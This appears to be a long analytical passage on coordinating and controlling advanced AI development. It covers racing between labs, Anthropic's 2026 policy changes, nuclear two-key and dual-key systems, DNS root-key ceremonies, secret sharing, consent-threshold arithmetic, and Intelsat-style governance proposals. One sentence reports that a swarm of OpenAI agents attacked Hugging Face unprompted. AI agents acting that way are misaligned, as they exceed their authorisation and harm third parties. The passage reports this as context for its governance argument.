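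This reply is strong, but people may remember successful dissidents better than reckless ones, and most of the famous dissidents were not risking irreversible harm to everyone. Even according to the post, sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution, though well-meaning people acting alone are only a minor part of that danger. A commenter suggested the reasonable compromise of encouraging independent thinking but requiring collective decisions on important actions. That would have protected Semmelweis's right to publish without letting one laboratory decide alone whether to release a modified virus.

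### Racing to keep up

The unilateralist's curse comes from honest mistakes. Racing is a separate problem because a developer that fears losing may go ahead even when it knows waiting would be safer. The main evidence for this in 2026 came from a company that had promised to wait.

Anthropic's earlier policies implied that it would pause if it could not keep the risks from its models acceptably low, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.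 Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

Anthropic replaced the general commitment with promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risks, but only while the lead lasts. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have strong protections, it will match those protections, delaying development if necessary. Neither promise applies if a close competitor is careless or if Anthropic cannot tell whether one is. If every company adopted the same policy, they might all be careful or all be careless, and no company would have promised to be careful first.

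The change was smaller than it looked. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent ones. They also think the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, since admitting it would trigger expensive measures or a pause. They came to see the new policy as more honest, though they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to promise less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

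Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, and it acknowledges in its policy that the situation it fears had not yet arisen. The change therefore shows that a company known for caution was unwilling to promise to pause and risk losing out, not that a careful company had already lost out by pausing.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies slow down together, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He thought that even one or two extra years to study such models could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic committed to the first of his three steps, letting independent evaluators work inside the company. The second required AI companies in democracies to agree on standards and on limits to the rate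 of progress, and the third required democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Several rivals agreed. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction and pointed to his own proposal for a standards body. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right but, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, later said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new abilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but do nothing to prevent accidents inside a laboratory.

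Others objected to the proposal or distrusted the people making it. The investor David Sacks, quoted in the Indian Express, said that companies worried about superintelligence could simply agree not to build it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the proposal a cartel. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* newspaper described the idea as an attempt to hold China back.

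Gomez's complaint is partly legal. American competition law forbids many agreements between rivals because such agreements usually raise prices or keep out newcomers. A company that pauses alone makes no agreement and runs little legal risk, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare. The risk grows as companies make commitments to one another. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, for example, have proposed that when one company's model fails a safety test, the others should also pause work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. Amodei wanted government support for such coordination, whereas Altman thought companies could begin without a legal exemption. Each side has a point, because competition protects customers from a monopoly but also makes companies afraid to slow down. An agreement that reduces that fear may also weaken the protection.

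Two months later, Anthropic slowed down a little on its own. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again argued that the risks depend on how developers build AI. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company moved the start of training for its next major model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and began to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. Amodei described the resulting delays as costly. The company's shares rose, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, which suggests that investors were not alarmed.

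This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that no developer can slow down alone, but the delay was short. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. A company can delay six weeks and stay near the front, but delaying two years for safety work, the upper end of what Amodei hoped a slowdown might gain, would almost certainly put it behind its competitors unless they waited too.

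### When rivalry makes a technology safer

Those who favour having several developers reply that rivals also expose each other's faults. Researchers at Amazon, which has its own AI models, found the way around Fable 5's safeguards that led to the export controls of June 2026. Under a monopoly, fewer outside experts would have the skill to find such a fault, and perhaps nobody would have a reason to publicise it.

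Rivals can also copy one another's good practices. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei, who says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Those companies then become more interested in the practices. Mowshowitz likes this effect but thinks the overall strategy has a serious drawback. Anthropic influences others by staying near the front, which encourages them to race too, and the practices it spreads may still be inadequate for superintelligence.

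Whether rivalry reduces the total danger depends partly on how often rivals catch each other's mistakes before they do serious harm. Suppose again that five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly releasing a harmful model. If the others catch each mistake in time with probability *d*, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − 0.1(1 − *d*))^5. For five developers to be as safe as a single developer whose mistakes nobody catches, *d* must be about 79 per cent. A company can withdraw a hosted model after a rival finds a fault, so *d* could conceivably be that high for ordinary faults. With open weights, a rival's warning would come too late unless someone had tested the model before its release.

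The comparison leaves out the danger of monopoly itself. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores the possibility that AGI could radically concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions. If that is likely, it may be worth accepting more accidents to keep several developers. But separate companies prevent such an outcome only if they stay close enough in ability to resist the leader, and a small advantage could grow quickly once AI does most AI research. They would also have to stay free of control by a single government.

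People are right to fear a race when one careless holder of a technology can do irreversible harm to everyone before the rest can react. They are right to fear a monopoly when mistakes are limited and visible, or when a single holder could make its power permanent. Advanced AI may pose both dangers. If so, several companies could continue to develop and sell models, but a company would need outside consent to take any of the few actions that nobody can undo.

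## Requiring several holders to agree before anyone can act

People can promise not to act without one another's consent, or they can build equipment that does not work without it. Nuclear forces have relied on such equipment since the late 1950s, and the internet's naming system since 2010. The equipment makes the need for consent hard to evade, but it can also stop people from acting when they need to.

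### Two people, two keys and a code

Under the two-person rule, the American armed forces do not let anyone be alone with a nuclear weapon or with the controls that launch one. At Delta One, a Cold War missile control centre in South Dakota, two officers would hear a coded order, check that it was genuine, open a small red safe and take one launch key each, according to the National Park Service. On the Titan II missile, the switches were too far apart for one person to turn both keys (Wellerstein, *Two-man rule*, 2018).

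The officers who hold the two keys check that a launch order is authentic, not whether the strike is wise. A US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone's consent, so the two keys protect against a rogue officer but not a rogue president. *All the King's Weapons* (2025), a Federation of American Scientists report on this presidential authority, has a section on "the fragility of norms".

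Keys can also divide control between countries. From 1959 to 1963, the Royal Air Force (RAF) operated 60 American Thor missiles in England. According to Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, the Americans first wanted their own servicemen to run the sites. This was politically awkward for the British government, but American law required the warheads to stay under American control. The two governments settled on a dual-key system. RAF crews controlled the launch and an American officer controlled the switch that armed the warhead, so neither country could use the missile alone.

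Britain later hosted American cruise missiles without a British key. Ministers relied on an understanding that the two governments would decide together. A member of the House of Lords asked what a British "finger on the safety catch" would cost (Hansard, the parliamentary record, 1983). The minister replied that Britain had owned and manned the Thor missiles, and gave an estimate for supplying all 160 cruise missiles. The government did not think a key was worth that much. But a key would have let Britain block a launch even if an American president ignored the understanding.

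A permissive action link is a coded lock that, according to the U.S. Air Force, prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed or fired until someone enters an authorised code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, partly because allied troops in Europe worked so close to American weapons. Like the launch codes that Moscow kept when Ukraine had Soviet missiles, a lock can stop whoever holds a weapon from using it. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes such controls as ways to "prevent or delay" unauthorised use, and people who keep a weapon for long enough may find a way around its lock.

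### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear weapons should always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the tension between these aims the "always/never" dilemma. Requiring more keys, codes or officers helps with "never", but gives an attacker more ways to prevent a legitimate response. For example, a lock that stops a rogue officer can also stop a loyal one whose headquarters the enemy has destroyed. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers add a third aim, unusually strict civilian control, which can conflict with both of the others.

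One way to address the dilemma is pre-delegation, in which a president authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. President Eisenhower wrote parts of such instructions himself. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven senior commanders had this authority at some point between Eisenhower's presidency and Gerald Ford's. One plan provided for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In 1968, President Johnson's advisers recommended changing it so that the response could be limited to one of the two countries.

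Pre-delegation costs far less than a communications network that could survive any attack, and the president can take back control once contact resumes. But a commander who must be able to act alone needs everything required to give a valid order. Feaver and Geers point out that such a commander could make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone lower in the chain of command. He might do so when a president would have preferred to wait. In 1957, General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviets massing planes for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off.

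War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that states have moved back and forth between "delegative" control, which gives commanders more freedom, and "assertive" control, which keeps more power at the centre. Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* adds that some states may change their arrangements as a crisis unfolds. Loosening control during a crisis removes checks when people are most frightened and have the least time to think.

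### The internet's root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let a computer check that an address is genuine. Each signature depends on one higher up, and the chain ends at a single root key. Someone who stole this key could help forge addresses for any name the system protects. If nobody could use the key, the signatures would eventually expire, and computers that check them would reject genuine addresses.

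ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, manages the root key through a service called IANA. About four times a year, IANA holds a signing ceremony at one of two secure sites, in California and Virginia, where tamper-resistant devices store the key. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the volunteers who help control the key, and its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets out how many of them must take part.

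| Role | Number of people | What each holds | Consent required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic officer | 14, seven for each site | The key to a deposit box at the site, which contains a smart card | Three of a site's seven, to activate a device |
| Recovery key share holder | 7 | A smart card with one share of the key that unlocks the backups | Five of seven, to recover that key |
| Backup representative | 12 | Nothing until a place becomes vacant | None |

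ICANN's staff control the safes that contain the deposit boxes and the devices. The officers and the staff can reach the smart cards only together, unless the staff break in. The cards also have a PIN, but IANA sets it to 11223344 on every card and publishes it, so protection depends on locks and witnesses.

The 14 officers come from 13 countries. None may work for ICANN or for Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, the list at the top of the naming system. ICANN (2010) also ruled that nobody could be both an officer and a share holder. These rules make it harder for one organisation to collect enough credentials to act alone.

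ICANN keeps the whole root key inside its devices and divides only the power to activate and recover it. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, an option that the US government considered in 2008, would have split the key itself among several operators. The officers help certify the keys that Verisign will use for the next three months, but they do not approve what Verisign signs with them.

### Splitting a secret

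The recovery cards rely on secret sharing, a technique that Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented independently in 1979. A person called the dealer divides the secret into *n* shares. Any *k* of them are enough to recover the secret, but fewer than *k* reveal nothing about it.

Shamir's method is easiest to follow when *k* is 2, because it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The dealer chooses a random slope, here 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The secret is the line's height at *x* = 0, a point that nobody receives. The heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16, which leave remainders of 10, 2 and 5, so the three shares are (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 5).

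The holders of (1, 10) and (2, 2) subtract to find the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from (1, 10) gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. The shares (2, 2) and (3, 5) also give a slope of 3, and going back two steps from (2, 2) gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. The shares (1, 10) and (3, 5) are two steps apart and differ by 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11, so the slope is 6/2 = 3 and the secret is again 7.

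The holder of (1, 10) alone learns nothing about the secret. A secret of 0 would fit a slope of 10, and a secret of 1 would fit a slope of 9. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to choose any slope. For a larger *k*, the dealer uses a curve that takes more points to determine, such as a polynomial of degree four for a 5-of-7 scheme of this type.

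If any *k* of *n* shares can reconstruct a secret, secret sharing protects the stored secret even when thieves steal up to *k* − 1 shares or the holders lose up to *n* − *k*. It doesn't protect against the dealer, who knows the secret from the start. It also stops working once the holders reconstruct the secret, because any holder who learns it can write it down and use it without the others' consent.

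A holder can also lie. If the second holder submits (2, 3) instead of (2, 2), the calculation with (1, 10) gives 6. The third share, (3, 5), would reveal a problem because the false line passes through (3, 7), but it would not reveal who had lied.

Designers can avoid reassembling the secret. In threshold signing, each holder uses a share to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into a valid signature without anyone seeing the whole key. IANA's devices similarly use the root key internally to keep people from seeing it. Protecting a secret this way is harder when people need to use it all the time. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested splitting an AI model's weights among the founding states of a joint project, but computers normally need all the weights to run the model, so whoever controls those computers might copy them.

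### The arithmetic of six out of nine

Suppose nine holders share control of an action and six must consent. If a proposal is harmful, each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly consenting. The chance that at least six do so is

84(0.1)^6(0.9)^3 + 36(0.1)^7(0.9)^2 + 9(0.1)^8(0.9) + (0.1)^9 ≈ 0.000064,

or about 0.006 per cent. The numbers 84, 36 and 9 count the ways to choose six, seven or eight of the nine holders. If a proposal is good and each holder rightly consents 90 per cent of the time, it fails only when at least four refuse. It succeeds about 99.2 per cent of the time.

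If there is also a 2 per cent chance that something, such as a forged report, misleads all nine into approving a harmful proposal, the total risk is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000064, or about 2.006 per cent. This is more than 300 times the earlier figure, and almost all of the risk comes from the shared mistake.

| Holders who must consent | Harmful action proceeds, independent errors only | Harmful action proceeds, with 2% shared error | Good action proceeds |
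|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 62% | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 7.2% | Almost 100% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 2.1% | 99.9% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 2.0% | 99.2% |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 2.0% | 94.7% |
| 8 | 0.000008% | 2.0% | 77.5% |
| 9 | 0.0000001% | 2.0% | 38.7% |

Raising the threshold from six holders to nine removes hardly any of the risk and blocks most good actions, whereas halving the chance of a shared mistake would remove about half the risk without blocking any good actions. Designers should therefore worry first about where the holders get their information. In November 1979, screens at several American command centres simultaneously showed a Soviet missile attack that was actually data from a training exercise. Asking more people who were looking at those screens would not have helped. Officers discovered the mistake by checking the satellites and radars directly.

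### Consent to start and power to stop

Under a 6-of-9 rule, any four holders can prevent an action from starting. The rule for stopping an action already under way can be different. For example, a designer might give each of the nine holders a switch that stops a project immediately.

A switch that lets any one of nine holders stop a project is very good at catching real danger. If each holder independently notices a danger only half the time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5^9, or 99.8 per cent. But if each also has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no danger, the chance that someone stops the project needlessly is 1 − 0.9^9, or 61 per cent. This is the unilateralist's curse, except that the most nervous holder decides the outcome instead of the most optimistic. Even if each holder's chance of a false alarm were only 1 per cent a month, the chance of at least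 one needless stop in a year would be 66 per cent.

| Holders needed to stop the project | Chance of stopping a real danger | Chance of a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 61% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 23% |
| 3 | 91.0% | 5.3% |

How many false stops people should tolerate depends on how much harm a stop would do. Most laboratory experiments can wait a day, but switching off a hospital's computers could kill patients. One compromise is to let any holder pause the project for 48 hours, after which it resumes unless four holders, enough to have refused permission in the first place, vote to extend the pause. The rules would also have to limit how often one holder could call a pause, or one opponent could keep the project stopped.

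A squadron of American Minuteman missiles has five control centres, and a launch normally requires commands from two of them. Another centre can send a signal to inhibit a launch that its crew believes is unauthorised, but a hostile or mistaken crew could use the same signal to interfere with a legitimate order.

### Choosing the threshold

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained how a group might choose *k*. They imagined someone who must choose a voting rule before knowing which side of future votes he will be on. External costs, the harms that other people's decisions may impose on him, fall as *k* rises and reach zero under unanimity, since he can then veto anything that would hurt him. Decision costs, the time and bargaining that agreement requires, rise with *k*. They rise steeply near unanimity because each remaining holder can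 demand large concessions in return for consent. The best *k* minimizes the sum of the two costs.

The curves differ between kinds of decision, so a group should not use the same threshold for everything. IANA, for example, requires three of seven officers for routine signing, which takes place in front of witnesses and produces signatures that are each valid for at most 21 days. It requires five of seven share holders to recover the key that unlocks the backups, where a mistake could expose the root key.

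Suppose the nine holders each make independent errors 10 per cent of the time, and good and harmful proposals are equally common. If the main drawback of a high threshold is that good proposals fail, the best threshold depends on how much worse it is to approve a harmful action than to miss a good one.

| How many times worse a harmful action is | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 5 of 9 |
| 9 to 729 | 6 of 9 |
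| 729 to about 59,000 | 7 of 9 |
| About 59,000 to 4.8 million | 8 of 9 |
| More than 4.8 million | 9 of 9 |

On these assumptions, unanimity is best only when a harmful action is almost five million times as bad as a missed opportunity. The 2 per cent chance of a shared mistake hardly changes the table, because it adds the same risk at every threshold. The boundaries would move if the holders were less reliable, and nobody knows a real group's error rates very precisely. Still, a designer who wants unanimity has to believe either that the harm would be extremely large compared with a missed opportunity, or that the holders are much less reliable than this example assumes.

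Critics of Buchanan and Tullock, including the political scientist Douglas Rae, objected that people also suffer when a group fails to act. If a factory already fills a town with smoke, a rule that requires the owner's consent to any change protects only the owner. A high threshold is therefore safest when the existing situation is safe. If an AI system is already running and seems to be getting more dangerous, requiring six of nine holders to agree before it can be shut down would make the danger harder to remove.

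### When extra holders reduce safety

The arithmetic assumes that people are as careful in a group as they would be alone. The political scientist Scott Sagan disputed this in 2004, arguing that adding guards to nuclear sites could make them less secure. Guards may relax because they expect colleagues to catch any mistake. Managers who feel well protected may take more risks. Each new guard might also turn out to be a thief or saboteur who already knows how the defences work.

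A 6-of-9 rule could lose most of its benefit if holders rely on one another. If each holder's chance of wrongly consenting rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the chance of a harmful action rises from 0.006 to about 2.5 per cent, nearly 400 times as high. A single holder with a 1 per cent error rate would then be safer than the group.

In August 2007, a US Air Force bomber mistakenly carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana. Several teams should have checked the missiles before the flight, but they skipped checks or relied on other people's work. The Air Force took about 36 hours to realise that the warheads were missing.

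Sagan's argument is a reason to make holders check independently, but it does not show that a single holder would be safer in general. Each holder can record a decision before seeing anyone else's, and organisers can test the group with false proposals. Outsiders can also watch. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, an internal witness records any departure from the ceremony's script, and an outside auditor attends. Members of the public can also attend. The officers sign their names to what they have seen, which gives them a reason to pay attention.

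Joint consent can also leave useful things unused. The law professor Michael Heller noticed in the 1990s that many shops in Moscow stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Several agencies and owners could each block the use of a shop, so setting up a kiosk was easier than getting everybody's permission. Heller called this the tragedy of the anticommons. It can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. If nine holders must all agree, and each independently approves 90 per cent of good proposals, about 61 per cent of good proposals will be blocked.

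Requiring fewer than all the holders to agree reduces the holdout problem, because no single holder can demand concessions for the last vote. Limiting joint consent to the few actions that need it helps even more. A laboratory might reasonably require six people to approve the release of a dangerous virus, but if the same six also had to approve orders for gloves, its staff would soon look for ways to avoid asking them.

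### Acting in an emergency

In an emergency, even a moderate threshold can be too high, because some holders may be out of reach. Suppose each of the nine has a 70 per cent chance of hearing about a good proposal in time, and those who do hear consent 90 per cent of the time. The chance that at least six consent falls from 99.2 per cent to about 56 per cent.

IANA deals with this partly by keeping spare people and time. It tries to bring four officers to each ceremony, although three are enough, and its *Trusted Community Representative Roles* requires officers to be able to travel to an emergency ceremony at about two or three days' notice. IANA needed some of this slack in February 2020, when the lock on a safe in California failed just before a ceremony. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), by one of the officers present, describes how a locksmith took two days to do a job that was supposed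 to take a few hours. Three officers were able to stay, and the ceremony went ahead only a few days late.

Two months later, the pandemic prevented officers from travelling. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*, four of them sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN, and its staff stood in for them. The officers agreed to this, but the staff temporarily held both sets of keys, which the system normally keeps apart.

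IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the deposit boxes while filming if the officers can neither come nor send their keys before the signatures expire. If every device fails and too few share holders are available, staff may create a temporary root key. The officers and share holders therefore make secret misuse very difficult, but they do not have a true veto, because IANA can publicly work around them to keep the system running.

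A temporary root key would work only for computers whose operators accepted it, so thousands of network operators provide a further check. They normally have plenty of time to accept a new key. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* shows that the current key appeared in the system in January 2025, 21 months before it began signing in October 2026. In an emergency, operators would have far less time, and some would probably lose service until they updated their equipment.

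An override of this kind suits a signing key because others can see the override and replace a bad key afterwards, but a mistaken missile launch cannot be undone. For irreversible actions, a safer emergency rule lets a few holders stop or delay the action but still requires the full threshold to go ahead. That rule does not resolve the always/never dilemma, since a country that fears a surprise attack may think delay is as dangerous as a mistaken launch.

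## Dividing ownership, votes and vetoes among states

When several states pay for a machine, they have to agree on who owns it, where it is located and how many votes each of them has, as well as who holds the keys and codes to operate it. States have made such agreements for satellites, uranium enrichment and particle physics, and similar agreements have recently been proposed for advanced AI.

### How the United States came to share its satellites

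In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first man into space, and President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. One answer was a worldwide system of communications satellites, a technology in which the Americans led. Without government involvement, AT&T, which carried almost all overseas calls from the United States, would probably have built its own system and served only rich countries. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the government wanted to reach poor countries too, partly to keep them from turning communist.

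In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to build the satellite system together with other countries. No ally had pressed for a joint system, and the United States had the technology and money to go ahead alone. But it needed other governments to allow ground stations and reserve radio frequencies, and a system imposed on them would have been poor propaganda. The United States negotiated with western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia, and avoided the United Nations, where it expected developing countries to demand equal votes. The group signed interim agreements in August 1964.

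Members of the new organisation, Intelsat, invested and voted in proportion to their expected use of the satellites. The negotiators estimated this from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which favoured a country that included Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes. New members could receive at most 17 per cent between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion, so the American share could not fall below 0.83 × 61, or about 50.6 per cent. (Forethought gives a starting share of 60.1 per cent and a floor of 50.5, but 0.83 × 60.1 is only 49.9.)

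Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, rather than a simple majority. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the Americans needed some European support. If members had not agreed after 60 days on budgets, contracts, launches or the choice of satellites, the extra share fell to 8.5 per cent. The United States could then pass these decisions with the support of Canada, Japan and Australia alone. In practice, members settled most questions without a vote.

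COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build it. Members got satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical information. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

### The settlement of 1971 and the sale

The United States got these terms quickly because it promised to renegotiate them. Both sides expected the American technical lead to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for a better deal later. The Americans mainly wanted control over the first decisions, above all the decision to use geostationary satellites. These stay above one point on the Earth and need much cheaper ground stations than the lower satellites AT&T was developing.

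The permanent agreements, which members began signing in August 1971, took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent regardless of how much the United States used the system, took management away from COMSAT by 1979 and gave members a procedure for setting up separate regional systems. Every state had one vote in a new assembly.

The rules for the board of governors weakened the American veto more than the cap did. According to Forethought, an important decision needed either two thirds of the weighted votes or the support of all but three governors. With 40 per cent, the United States could prevent a two-thirds majority, but the other governors could still pass the decision without it. To block a decision for certain, the Americans needed three other governors to join them. As other countries used the satellites more, the American share fell well below the cap,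 to about a quarter by the 1980s.

Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade, while a Soviet rival, Intersputnik, stayed small. It then faced competition from domestic satellites, regional systems and finally fibre-optic cables. In 1984 President Reagan decided that competition was in the national interest. According to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, new satellite companies complained that Intelsat's treaty status and ownership by national telephone companies gave it unfair advantages. Intelsat's own managers thought a private company could decide faster, and its members privatised it in July 2001.

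Intelsat shows that a leading country will sometimes accept real limits on its control of a strategic technology and later give up more of that control. But the United States gave up its majority only after it had made the choices it cared about most. This did little harm with satellites, because the other members could still build their own. If the first few years of AGI settled which country was militarily dominant, a promise to share power afterwards would be worth much less.

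### Urenco and CERN

Countries that enrich uranium have to keep their centrifuge designs secret, whereas Intelsat's members could safely share its technical information. In the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to develop centrifuges together, and they created a company, Urenco, to run the enrichment plants. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of it, and two German power companies own the rest. A committee of the three governments, each with a veto, supervises exports, secrecy and safeguards.

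Urenco separates the use of its technology from knowledge of how it works. Its plant in New Mexico supplies American power stations using centrifuges that come from Europe as "black boxes" that the Americans may run but not study or copy.

This secrecy failed early. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, which used them to make material for bombs. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Each of the three governments could veto an official export, but their vetoes could not stop an employee from stealing the designs. A joint AI project would have the same weakness, and a thief would need to copy only a file.

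CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gives each member state one vote, although Germany alone pays about a fifth of the budget. Most decisions need a simple majority, and members aim for consensus. Equal votes were controversial when states founded CERN in 1954. Large contributors can tolerate them because CERN does no military work and publishes its results, so losing a vote about a new detector does not make a country less safe.

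Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers CERN a weak model for frontier AI, which has military uses and is valuable enough to steal. He prefers a comparison with the F-35 fighter programme. The United States led it, and allies joined in tiers that reflected how much they paid, how much technology they received and how soon they got their aircraft. The programme became notorious for delays and overspending.

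### Three proposals for AI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill proposes a project based on Intelsat. Its nine founders would be the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, to make it easier for China to join later.

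The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and would pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times as large as they would otherwise be. Its members would need its permission for any other training run above 10^27 FLOP. Non-members that kept to the same limit would be "in good standing" and would receive a share of the profits and cheap access to some models. Countries that did not keep to the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

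In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) outlines a model that relies on shareholders instead of a treaty organisation. One or more companies would develop AGI under the laws of a host country, probably the United States, and people and governments everywhere could buy shares, with a limit of perhaps 20 per cent for any one country. Bostrom thinks company law and property rights may withstand pressure better than an institution created for the purpose. Foreign governments might also be less inclined to race against or sabotage a company they partly owned.

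Bostrom suggests several classes of share, which would separate votes from profits. In his illustration, a share carries 1, 10 or 1,000 votes depending on its class. If a company issued 900 shares of the first class, 90 of the second and 10 of the third, the owners of the third class would receive 1 per cent of the profits but hold 10,000 of the 11,800 votes, or about 85 per cent. A 20 per cent limit on one country's shares would therefore do little to restrict its control unless the limit also applied to votes.

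The third proposal would stop development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. By 2025, companies had already released several models trained with more compute than the higher limit. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, but people could keep using existing AI.

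An executive council would govern the treaty. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus. The two could add members and invite other countries to debate but not vote. Each could also veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

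| | MacAskill | Bostrom | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine founding countries; other countries and large companies may join | Anyone who buys shares | As many countries as possible, led by the US and China |
| Votes | In proportion to investment, for countries only | By share, with some shares carrying many more votes | One each for the US and China, who must agree |
| What is built or banned | One project builds AGI and then superintelligence; other large training runs need its permission | One or more companies build AGI | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence are banned |
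| Who can block | The US alone, or any four founders, on major decisions | The host government; otherwise whoever has enough votes | The US or China |

Baruch attacked the veto in 1946 and the Soviet Union defended it. Scher and colleagues accept it because no agreement can work without both countries. A veto is less dangerous in their treaty than in a joint project, since a deadlock leaves the ban in place. It could still do harm if the limits needed to change. For example, if better algorithms made 10^24 FLOP too high a limit, either country could refuse to lower it. The council also approves special inspections of suspicious sites. If approval also requires consensus, either country could block an inspection on its own territory.

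### Counting MacAskill's votes

MacAskill gives the United States 52 per cent of the project's equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, or just under 2 per cent each on average. He reserves 10 per cent for countries in good standing and offers the remaining 23 per cent in stages to countries, companies and individuals who join later. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States would decide them alone.

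Major decisions include when to deploy a model, whether to publish its weights and what goals to give it. They need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The Council of the European Union has a similar double test, which usually requires 55 per cent of member states representing 65 per cent of the population. Under MacAskill's test, the United States could block any major decision, because the others would have at most 48 per cent of the votes. Any four of the other founders could also block a decision.

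How much support the United States would need to get its way depends on how the project counts unsold equity and equity owned by companies. Companies would have no votes, but MacAskill does not say whether their shares would count towards the total. He also does not make clear whether non-members could vote with the equity reserved for them.

| How the project counts the other 33 per cent | US share of the vote | What the US needs for a major decision |
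|---|---|---|
| It drops out, and only the founders' 67 points count | 77.6% | Five other founders |
| Countries in good standing vote with their 10 points; the rest drops out | 67.5% | Five other founders |
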